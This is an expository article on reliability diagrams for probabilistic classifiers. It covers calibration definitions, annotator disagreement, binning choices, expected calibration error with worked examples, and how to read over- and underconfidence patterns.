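# Reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers: reading overconfidence and underconfidence, and their limits when labels are split

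## Confidence, correctness and label distributions

A reliability diagram shows whether a model's stated probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. The horizontal axis gives the probability the model assigned to its predictions, and the vertical axis gives the share of those predictions that were correct. A diagonal line marks perfect agreement, or calibration. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) starts by asking whether 80% of predictions are correct when a model gives them a probability of 80%. People act on these probabilities. In an example from *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist who sees 90% beside a diagnosis may order fewer follow-up checks.

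A probabilistic classifier gives each input a probability for every possible class, and these probabilities sum to 1. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses pictures of cats, dogs and toads as an example. For one picture, the output is $f(x) = (0.78, 0.12, 0.10)$, with the classes in that order. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.78. The prediction counts as correct if the picture's label is "cat". Accuracy is the share of correct predictions in a set of inputs. In Pavlovic's set of nine pictures, the model gets six right, an accuracy of 0.67, and its average confidence is about 0.72.

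Calibration is a property of a group of predictions and can't be judged from a single one. Each prediction is either correct or incorrect, so any confidence strictly between 0 and 1 differs from the outcome. In Lane's example, a confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not. But if a model gives ten inputs a confidence of 0.7 each and seven of the ten predictions are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten.

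### Three definitions of calibration

The oldest definition concerns one event that either happens ($Y=1$) or does not ($Y=0$), such as rain tomorrow. Here $f(X)$ is a single number, the forecast probability of the event:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

In other words, the event happens on a share $p$ of the occasions when the forecast is $p$. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the example that, across all past forecasts near .80, the event should have happened about 80% of the time.

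With three or more classes, most machine-learning work looks only at the class that the model ranks first. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, require

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The event has changed. It is no longer "rain" or "cat" but "the model's first choice matches the label", and the probabilities of the other classes drop out of sight.

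The full-vector definition keeps them in. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, ask that the whole output match the observed frequencies at once:

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } q$$

If the model's full probability vector is calibrated, then among all the pictures for which it outputs exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% should be cats, 20% dogs and 10% toads. Per-class calibration is an intermediate version that checks each class's probability separately, regardless of the other entries in the vector.

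Guo and colleagues call a model that meets the top-class condition "perfectly calibrated". Vaicenavicius and colleagues object that this condition is much weaker than the full one, and they build a small model to prove it. The model has three classes and six possible outputs, all equally common:

| First class: stated → observed | Second class: stated → observed | Third class: stated → observed |
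|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.1 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row. The top class occurs with frequencies 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6, so the model passes the top-class test. It also passes the per-class test. For example, in the two rows where it gives the first class a probability of 0.1, that class occurs with frequencies 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. Yet two of the three stated probabilities in every row are off by 0.1, and these errors cancel when the rows are pooled.

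The usual reliability diagram for a multi-class model shows the result of a top-class test, which ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Whether this matters depends on how the prediction is used. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of two classifiers given the same road scene. Both assign 0.9 to "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other assigns it to "animal". A top-class test treats the two outputs as identical, though a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently.

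### Who decides what the label is

All of these formulas take $Y$ as given. For rain, somebody reads $Y$ from a gauge. For pictures and sentences, $Y$ comes from people, called annotators, who look at or read each item and choose a class. When annotators choose different classes, somebody has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

Annotators often disagree in natural language inference, a task where they read a short context and a statement, then decide whether the statement is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the ChaosNLI dataset, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new judgements for each of several thousand items. In one item, the context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and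 the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. Both choices are understandable, because parachutes exist to bring people down safely, but the context does not mention safety or falling.

The label distribution of an item is the share of a population of annotators who would choose each class. Nobody can ask the whole population, so researchers estimate it from the votes they have. If $n_k$ of $m$ annotators chose class $k$, the estimate is

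$$\hat{\pi}_k(x) = \frac{n_k}{m}$$

which for the parachute item gives 0.5 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The mode of the distribution is the class with the largest share. The majority-vote label is the class that most annotators chose, used from then on as if it were the only correct answer. "Majority" is a loose word here, since the winner need not reach half. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, list a ChaosNLI item about a woman at a loom for which 35 annotators chose entailment, 34 contradiction and 31 neutral.

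When two or more classes each draw a large share of the annotators, the label distribution is multimodal (a term unrelated here to models that take both images and text). The parachute item is a clear example, and it shows what the majority-vote label leaves out. Its label in the original dataset was entailment, based on five votes, three for entailment and two for neutral. After 100 votes the two classes tie, but ChaosNLI still lists entailment as the majority label.

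Five votes give little evidence about an item's label distribution. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares inference from text with inference from images, sorts items by the five possible patterns of five votes: 5-0-0, 4-1-0, 3-2-0, 3-1-1 and 2-2-1. But the same pattern can come from populations with very different label distributions. Another item in ChaosNLI describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement that she is listening to music. Its original votes also went three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

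Such reversals were common among the items that Nie and colleagues picked from the standard inference collections SNLI and MNLI. They deliberately chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Those rates are a poor guide to inference items in general, since most draw far more agreement, but they suggest that a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of which answer most people would give.

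Nie and colleagues tried to rule out careless annotation as the cause of the split votes. They screened annotators with a test, mixed in easy items with known answers, and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on those items. They then had a separate panel label 200 items from each collection, again with 100 votes per item. The vote shares were close to the original panel's. The majority labels were less stable, and on the MNLI items the two panels' majorities matched only 86% of the time. So the distribution is more reproducible than the majority label, at least where people are split.

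Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that whether a single correct label makes sense depends on the question. It does for "Does this image contain a bird?" or for the capital of Italy, where nearly everyone agrees, but often does not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank separates such plausible variation from errors, such as slips of attention, though the two are not always easy to tell apart from the votes alone. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports an inference task on which annotators disagreed because they had difficulty imagining a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct. A split vote is therefore a reason to suspect that two answers are defensible, but does not prove it.

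The same problem arises with images. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) describes CIFAR-10H, a collection of small images with an average of 51 human labels each. Tao and colleagues show a blurry image from this collection that some people labeled a cat, others a dog and others a bird.

There are then at least two candidates for $Y$. Tao and colleagues write $y^*$ for the majority-vote label and $\tilde{y}$ for a label drawn at random from the label distribution, like the answer of one randomly chosen annotator. The two are the same when all annotators agree. On the parachute item, a prediction of entailment is correct against $y^*$ but has a probability of one half of being correct against $\tilde{y}$. The same model outputs can therefore be calibrated against one kind of label and miscalibrated against the other.

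The label distribution is itself a simplification. Baan and colleagues assume that all annotators draw their labels independently from one distribution per item, but they acknowledge that the annotators may include subgroups. A 50-50 split could come from annotators who are all unsure or from two groups that are each quite sure of different labels.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists, who first needed reliability diagrams, did not have this problem. They were trying to quantify the uncertainty of their forecasts in the early twentieth century, and the US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of rain probabilities in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). This left a long record of stated probabilities to compare with the actual weather. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation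 and Temperature*, drew on American programmes of this kind and concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. "Reliable" here means calibrated, which is how the diagram got its name. Meteorologists still use it; the Met Office, Britain's weather service, prepares reliability diagrams for its long-range forecasts of events such as an unusually warm spring in Europe.

Machine-learning papers often credit the diagram to a 1983 article by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, "The comparison and evaluation of forecasters". Their larger concern was how to choose between forecasters who are all well calibrated, so they did not intend calibration as a complete measure of skill. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes the two extremes. A perfect forecaster states only 0 or 1 and is always correct.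 A useless forecaster repeats the prior probability every time, for instance 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts can imitate the second's.

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used reliability diagrams to test the small neural networks of the day on yes-or-no tasks, and found that the networks were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used the diagrams to compare a 5-layer network, LeNet, with a 110-layer one, ResNet, on a set of images with 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper led to much more work on calibration, which spread the top-class definition, in which every prediction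 is either right or wrong. Baan and colleagues point out that this definition assumes a single true label for each item.

The finding about ResNet does not apply to all newer networks. Lane's review cites later work in which recent networks, especially those without convolutions (the sliding image filters that ResNet uses), are among the best calibrated.

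## How a reliability diagram is built

To compare LeNet with ResNet, Guo and colleagues sorted each network's predictions into bins of similar confidence and computed the accuracy of each bin. Researchers still use this procedure. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a new way to train calibrated classifiers, uses it with bins of the same width. Binning is necessary because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. A test set may contain only one prediction with a confidence of exactly 0.8137, and the accuracy of a single prediction can only be 0 or 1.

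### The steps

1. Run the model on labeled items that played no part in its training. For each item $i$, record the confidence $\hat{p}_i$. Also record the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 if the predicted class matches the label and 0 if it does not.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins (ten bins of width 0.1 are typical) and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For each bin $B_m$, which holds $|B_m|$ predictions, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy:

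$$\text{mean confidence: } \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_m} \hat{p}_i}{|B_m|} \qquad \text{accuracy: } \text{acc}(B_m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_m} c_i}{|B_m|}$$

4. Plot one point for each bin that isn't empty, with the mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the accuracy on the vertical axis.
5. Draw the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two are equal.
6. Above or below the diagram, add a histogram of the number of predictions in each bin.

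The first step needs care because software can report more than one number as "confidence". Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, test Laya, a model that reads a text and picks from a list of options. Laya returns the probability of its chosen option and a score for how concentrated the whole distribution is. On 1,040 synthetic items labeled by a language model, Laya's accuracy was 68.8%, the probability of the chosen option averaged 0.718, and the concentration score averaged 0.469. A diagram drawn from the concentration score would make Laya look badly underconfident, but that score doesn't estimate the chance of being correct.

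The bins also need a rule for values that fall on an edge. Guo and colleagues put a confidence of exactly 0.8 in the bin that ends at 0.8, not the one that starts there. Under this rule a probability of exactly 0 belongs to no bin, so Khan and Misri's code puts it in the first bin.

Many papers use bars instead of points. Lane finds bars slightly more common than lines but recommends lines because they make it easier to see how far the accuracy is from the diagonal.

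### A worked example

Suppose a model has made 100 predictions, with 20 in each of the five confidence bins above 0.5. A bin's gap is its accuracy minus its mean confidence.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 13 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
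| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.96 | 16 | 0.80 | −0.16 |

The diagram therefore has five points: (0.55, 0.60), (0.65, 0.65), (0.75, 0.70), (0.85, 0.75) and (0.96, 0.80). The first is slightly above the diagonal, the second is on it, and the other three are increasingly far below it, which indicates overconfidence in the three highest bins.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces these gaps to one number. It is the average absolute gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

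$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Each bin here has a weight of 20/100, or 0.2, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.2 \times (0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.16) = 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$$

In their survey *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) prefer to read the first E in ECE (expected calibration error) as "estimated", because the number comes from a sample rather than the whole population of inputs.

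To show the worst case, one can instead report the largest absolute gap, often called the maximum calibration error. Here it is 0.16, from the top bin. It ignores how many predictions a bin holds, so a bin with a single wrong prediction at a confidence of 0.95 would raise it to 0.95. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) also lists a "calibration error" that adds up the gaps without weights. That would be 0.36 for the same model, so it's worth checking which formula each paper used before comparing their figures.

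A simpler check is to compare the model's mean confidence with its accuracy over all 100 predictions. The mean confidence is 0.752 and 70 predictions are correct, so the model is overconfident by 0.052 on average. This is smaller than the ECE because the overall difference keeps the signs of the gaps:

$$0.2 \times (0.05 + 0 - 0.05 - 0.10 - 0.16) = 0.2 \times (-0.26) = -0.052$$

The lowest bin has a positive gap, which contributes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. This adds 0.01 to the ECE, but in the overall difference it cancels 0.01 of the overconfidence in other bins, which accounts for the 0.02 between the two figures. In general, the overall difference can't be larger than the ECE, and the two are equal only if no two bins have gaps of opposite sign. A model's mean confidence could even equal its accuracy while every bin was far from the diagonal.

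Errors can also cancel inside a bin, and the ECE doesn't detect this. Khan and Misri found an example in Laya. The model's confidence was too high by 0.22 on average on questions with eleven or more options, and too low by about 0.05 on questions with three to five. The ECE over all 1,065 items was 0.073, but when they computed it separately for each of four question types and averaged the results, it was 0.143. The diagram for all the items was close to the diagonal because underconfident and overconfident predictions fell into the same bins.

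### Why the histogram is part of the diagram

The five points in the worked example don't determine an ECE of 0.072. That figure also depends on there being 20 predictions in each bin. Here are two other ways to get exactly the same five points from 100 predictions:

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | First model: correct / total | Second model: correct / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
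| 0.65 | 0.65 | 39 / 60 | 13 / 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 7 / 10 | 7 / 10 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 15 / 20 | 15 / 20 |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 4 / 5 | 36 / 45 |

The first model makes most of its predictions where it is perfectly calibrated, and its ECE is 0.0355. The second makes nearly half of its predictions where it is most overconfident, and its ECE is 0.0995. Without a histogram, their diagrams are identical. A reader can tell from the points only that the ECE lies between the smallest and largest absolute gaps, here 0 and 0.16. The reader can see the largest gap because it doesn't depend on the counts, but can't work out the overall accuracy, which does.

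Guo and colleagues point this out and put histograms above their diagrams of LeNet and ResNet. According to Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, most later papers dropped the histogram. They warn that even with a histogram, the diagram can mislead at first glance, because a large gap is noticeable even when it comes from only a couple of predictions. Some authors write the count beside each point or scale the point's size to it. Khan and Misri draw their counts on a logarithmic axis, which keeps small bins visible next to very large ones.

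### Where to put the point within a bin

Dimitriadis and colleagues report that some researchers plot each bin's accuracy against the mean confidence of its predictions, while others plot it against the bin's midpoint. The mean is better because a calibrated model's points should then fall on the diagonal, apart from random variation, however the confidences are spread within the bin. If a model is calibrated, a prediction with confidence $p$ has probability $p$ of being correct, so the expected number of correct predictions in a bin is the sum of the confidences, and the expected accuracy is their mean. With midpoints, the points should fall on the diagonal only if the confidences in each bin happen to average to its midpoint.

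Silva Filho and colleagues use an extreme example with two bins, split at 0.5, to show how badly midpoints can mislead. A model gives four items a probability of 0, though one is positive, and gives four others a probability of 1, though only three are positive. Its probabilities are off by 0.25 in both bins. But the bin midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, which match the observed frequencies of positives, so both points land on the diagonal. Midpoints can also make a good model look miscalibrated. A model that gives a probability of 0 to a negative item and 1 to a positive one has made no error, but its points appear off the diagonal, at (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 1).

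Plotting a bin at its midpoint instead of its mean confidence misplaces the point by at most half the bin's width, or 0.05 with ten bins. Silva Filho and colleagues take this limit from Bröcker and Smith's *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (2006). In the worked example, using midpoints would affect only the top bin, where the midpoint of 0.95 would change the gap from −0.16 to −0.15. But the confidences of modern networks tend to cluster in the highest bins. If a calibrated model's predictions between 0.9 and 1 had a mean confidence of 0.99, a diagram with midpoints would show the model as underconfident by 0.04 in that bin.

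Weather forecasting still uses midpoints. The *Probability Verification* page from NOAA, the American government's weather and ocean agency, groups forecasts into 10% intervals and lists the midpoints as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The problem disappears where forecasters state only round numbers such as 10% or 20%, because each value can have its own bin.

### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The steps above use equal-width bins, whose edges are fixed in advance, so the number of predictions in each bin depends on the model. Equal-count bins come from sorting the predictions by confidence and cutting the sorted list into $M$ groups of the same size. Their edges depend on the model, and the bins are narrow where there are many predictions and wide where there are few.

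Pavlovic's example has nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, with confidences of 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92. The predictions at 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92 are wrong. Pavlovic uses five equal-width bins. The two lowest are empty and the others hold two, four and three pictures, with gaps of −0.045, +0.0625 and −0.20, which give an ECE of about 0.104. Three equal-count bins would hold three pictures each. Only the picture at 0.63 changes bins, joining the two below it, but the gaps become −0.24, +0.29 and −0.20 and the ECE rises to about 0.244. Nine predictions are far too few for either ECE to be reliable, but the choice of bins can change the result for larger sets too.

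Equal-count bins all have the same weight, so the ECE is the plain average of the absolute gaps, and a reader who knows the bins were made this way can compute it from the points alone. The histogram is still useful because it shows the number of predictions behind each point. In the Python library scikit-learn, the function `sklearn.calibration.calibration_curve` offers both equal-width bins ("uniform") and equal-count bins ("quantile"). It returns the mean probability and the observed frequency for each bin but not the counts, so users who choose "uniform" have to count the predictions themselves if they want an ECE.

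Some methods combine equal-width and equal-count binning. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges neighbors until they hold enough forecasts. Most of its forecast probabilities are close to zero, so strict equal-count bins would put all the rare high probabilities into one very wide bin. To avoid this, the paper caps the width of merged bins at 0.1. It also plots each point at the bin's mean forecast, since midpoints are especially misleading when bins have different widths.

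### Three versions of the diagram

Everything so far has used the top-class version, which plots the accuracy of the model's first choice against its confidence. With $K$ classes the confidence can't be below $1/K$ (0.5 for two classes), so the diagram is always empty to the left of that value. Silva Filho and colleagues trace this version, now popular in machine learning, to psychological research from 1977, which called it the half-range method when there were two alternatives.

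The older version plots the stated probability of one chosen event against how often the event happened. The steps are the same, but the event's probability replaces the confidence, and the outcome is 1 if the event occurred. The points can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint Hallenbeck's 1920 table, which sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. The 40% to 49% bin had 15 forecasts, and it rained after 8 of them, or 53%.

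A model with two classes can be drawn either way, and the two diagrams can look quite different. Suppose that the 100 predictions of the worked example were about rain, and that in both the lowest and the highest bin half the predictions were "rain" and half "no rain", equally accurate. A confidence of 0.96 in "no rain" is a probability of 0.04 for rain. Those two bins then split into four groups of ten days:

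| Stated probability of rain | Days with rain | Point in the rain diagram | Point in the top-class diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 of 10 | (0.04, 0.20) | (0.96, 0.80) |
| 0.45 | 4 of 10 | (0.45, 0.40) | (0.55, 0.60) |
| 0.55 | 6 of 10 | (0.55, 0.60) | (0.55, 0.60) |
| 0.96 | 8 of 10 | (0.96, 0.80) | (0.96, 0.80) |

When the stated probability $p$ is below 0.5 and rain occurs with frequency $f$, the point $(p, f)$ in the rain diagram becomes $(1-p, 1-f)$ in the top-class diagram. The gap changes from $f-p$ to $p-f$, so a point above the diagonal moves below it. For example, the point for days with a stated probability of 0.04 is above the diagonal in the rain diagram, although the model was too sure that those days would be dry. An underconfident model's curve is above the diagonal throughout the top-class diagram but S-shaped in the rain diagram. Mucsányi and colleagues advise readers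 to check the axis labels of any diagram for a two-class model.

The top-class diagram also loses information, because it pools predictions of rain with predictions of no rain. For example, a model might give rain a probability of 0.8 on 100 days, 90 of which are wet, and 0.2 on another 100 days, 30 of which are wet. It understates the chance of rain by 0.10 in both groups, so both points in the rain diagram are 0.10 above the diagonal. In the top-class diagram, all 200 predictions have a confidence of 0.8. The model is right on 90 of the first 100 days and 70 of the second, an accuracy of 80%, so its one point is on the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues say that top-class and per-class calibration are equivalent when there are only two classes, but this example shows that they are not, unless one checks predictions of rain and predictions of no rain separately.

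The third version extends the event diagram to several classes by drawing one diagram per class. In the "cat" diagram, the event is that the label is "cat". Every item appears in every diagram, including items for which the class was not the model's first choice. With two classes, Lane notes, the second diagram is redundant because the first determines it.

With three or more classes, the additional diagrams can show errors that the top-class diagram partly averages out. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 30 predictions and three classes. In the top-class diagram, the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds 11 predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.45. Seven of them are for the first class, with a mean confidence of 0.77, and only two are correct. The other four are for the third class, with a mean confidence of 0.72, and three are correct. The overconfidence is nearly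 all in the first class, whose own diagram has a gap of −0.48 in this bin, compared with −0.30 in the top-class diagram.

Each version has its own ECE. For the same 30 predictions, the top-class ECE is 0.212, while the three per-class ECEs are 0.187, 0.147 and 0.202, which average 0.179. An ECE is therefore ambiguous unless its version is stated, even if the number of bins is known.

None of the three versions tests whether the model's whole probability vector matches the observed frequencies. One could sort the vectors themselves into bins, but with many classes there would be a huge number of bins, most of them empty. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show that for up to four classes one can plot the whole vector, with arrows from the average prediction in each bin to the observed class frequencies.

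## Reading gaps above and below the diagonal

In the top-class diagram, a point below the diagonal marks a bin where the model was right less often than its confidence implied. The gap (accuracy minus mean confidence) is negative, and the model is overconfident there. A point above the diagonal has a positive gap and marks underconfidence. The ECE drops the sign, so readers need the curve to see which kind of error a model makes and at what confidence, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out. Many papers instead subtract accuracy from mean confidence, which makes a positive gap mean overconfidence, so it helps to check the order before comparing their figures.

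### Four common shapes

If all the points are below the diagonal, anyone who relies on the stated confidence will see more errors than they expect. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked language models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98, but only about 82% of them were correct. A user who relied on that average would expect about two errors per hundred answers and get about eighteen.

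The same gap matters more at high confidence. At a confidence of 0.75, a gap of −0.05 means the error rate is 30% instead of the implied 25%. At 0.96, it means the error rate is 9% instead of 4%, more than double.

If all the points are above the diagonal, the answers are better than their confidence suggests, and people check or discard good ones unnecessarily. In *UniJev*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose between listed answers to questions about text, images and video. For one version of the model, about half the image predictions had confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, and nearly all of these were correct. Only 3% of image predictions were above 0.95. A cut-off of 0.95 would therefore send almost every image question to a human reviewer, including the half that the model nearly always answered correctly.

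Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where cautious predictions are often preferable. That seems right if low confidence leads to an easy second check. But understating the probability of a serious illness can delay treatment.

A curve can also start above the diagonal and end below it, which means that accuracy rises with confidence but too slowly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 four-option questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close to this pattern. Nearly all of its confidences were either around 25%, the level of a pure guess, or between 80% and 100%. It was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions and severely overconfident on spatial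 puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Lowering every confidence would help with the puzzles but worsen the underconfidence on the unknowable questions, so the confidences need to move toward the middle instead.

When a curve crosses the diagonal from below to above, the confidences are too close together. Low-confidence answers are correct less often than their confidence implies, and high-confidence answers are correct more often.

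When the line is flat, accuracy is the same at every confidence, so keeping only the answers above a confidence cut-off will not reduce the error rate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five of six frontier language models, whose stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. The models did differ reliably in their average confidence, so a stated confidence was mostly evidence of which model had answered.

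If a curve rises steadily, the confidences are useful for sorting answers even when the curve is far below the diagonal. Wang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Further training with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO changed their model's gap on images from +0.054 to −0.114, but the AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.923. Someone who reviews the least confident tenth of the answers would hardly notice the difference, but someone who accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.9 would notice it.

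### Underconfidence in the event diagram

In the rain diagram, predictions of "no rain" change sides of the diagonal, so underconfidence appears as an S-shape. Suppose a model is underconfident about both rain and no rain. When its confidence is 0.6 it is right 75% of the time, and when its confidence is 0.8 it is right 90% of the time. In the top-class diagram both points are above the diagonal. In the rain diagram there are four:

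| Stated probability of rain | Observed frequency of rain | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | below |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | below |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | above |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | above |

An overconfident model gives the mirror image, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

If the curve in the rain diagram is above the diagonal everywhere, it rains more often than forecast at every forecast probability, so the forecasts are biased toward dry weather. This is different from underconfidence, because the model is too unsure when it predicts rain but too sure when it predicts no rain.

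Some older classifiers produce the S-shape because they use maximum-margin methods, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that these methods distort probabilities in this way, as *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

### The 100 predictions again

In the worked example with 100 predictions, the curve crosses the diagonal. It runs from (0.55, 0.60) to (0.96, 0.80), so accuracy rises by 20 percentage points while confidence rises by 41. Predictions with higher confidence are more often correct, but the confidences exaggerate the differences in accuracy.

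The top bin matters most to anyone using this model. Its mean confidence of 0.96 implies an error rate of 4%, but the actual rate is 20%. If a user accepts all 40 predictions above 0.8, the stated confidences imply about four errors, but there are nine. To find the confidence that matches the accuracy they want, users should start from the vertical axis. For 75% accuracy, they would read across from 0.75 to the curve and then down to a confidence of about 0.85.

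The underconfidence in the lowest bin deserves less weight. One fewer correct prediction out of 20 would have put that point exactly on the diagonal, so chance could easily explain the gap.

### How pooling hides opposite errors

Laya, the model whose bins mixed underconfident and overconfident predictions, shows how errors cancel across a whole test set. These are the gaps that Khan and Misri found for its four question types, and what each contributes to the overall gap:

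| Question type | Items | Gap | Share of items × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | +0.054 | +0.0345 |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | −0.225 | −0.0570 |
| Score | 89 | −0.083 | −0.0069 |
| Two options | 25 | +0.117 | +0.0027 |
| All | 1,065 | −0.027 | −0.0267 |

Laya's overall gap is only −0.027 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On questions with eleven or more options, its average confidence is 0.947 but its accuracy is 0.722. The errors on the two smallest groups could be due to chance, so the cancellation is essentially between the two types of choice question.

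Laya's settings explain part of this. Laya divides its raw scores by a number called a temperature, which depends on the question type, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. Laya uses 0.5 for questions with eleven or more options, but Khan and Misri's fits give a value above 1 for those questions.

This has large consequences for anyone who uses one cut-off for all questions. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 gives an error rate of 16.0%. Khan and Misri then looked for cut-offs that would keep errors to 10%. A single cut-off had to be very high to exclude the confident mistakes on long lists of options. It accepted only 6.9% of all items, and 13.0% of those were still wrong. Using a separate cut-off for each question type, the system could accept 45.4% of items with an error rate of 10.3%. The items are synthetic, so these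 figures may not carry over to real support tickets, but the arithmetic of the cancellation would be the same.

Splitting by question type may still hide differences between languages. Among questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 0.22 on Japanese and overconfident by 0.15 on Arabic text. But the multilingual set has only 322 items in 12 languages, so chance probably exaggerates these differences.

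The model in *UniJev* that was underconfident on images shows the same problem across media. Over all 3,124 test questions, its accuracy was 79.2% and its mean confidence 0.753, so it was underconfident overall. Its accuracy exceeded its mean confidence by 0.054 on images and 0.066 on video, but fell 0.018 below it on text. Only 70% of the text answers with confidence above 0.95 were correct. That figure is imprecise because there were only about 40 such answers, but it is far below the near-perfect accuracy on images at a slightly lower confidence. Raising all the confidences to fix the overall gap would make the model more overconfident on text.

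*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) found that image models were overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others. One vision transformer was underconfident on 48% of its classes and overconfident on the other 52%.

Wang and colleagues also tested OneJev, a released model that answers the same kinds of questions. On video, its accuracy was 73.5% and its mean confidence was 0.735, so it had no overall gap, but its ECE was 0.061. Some of that ECE is due to chance, because there were only 502 questions across 15 bins.

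### Calibration without skill

A model can also have every point on the diagonal and be useless. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day, the diagram has a single point, at (0.3, 0.3), but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

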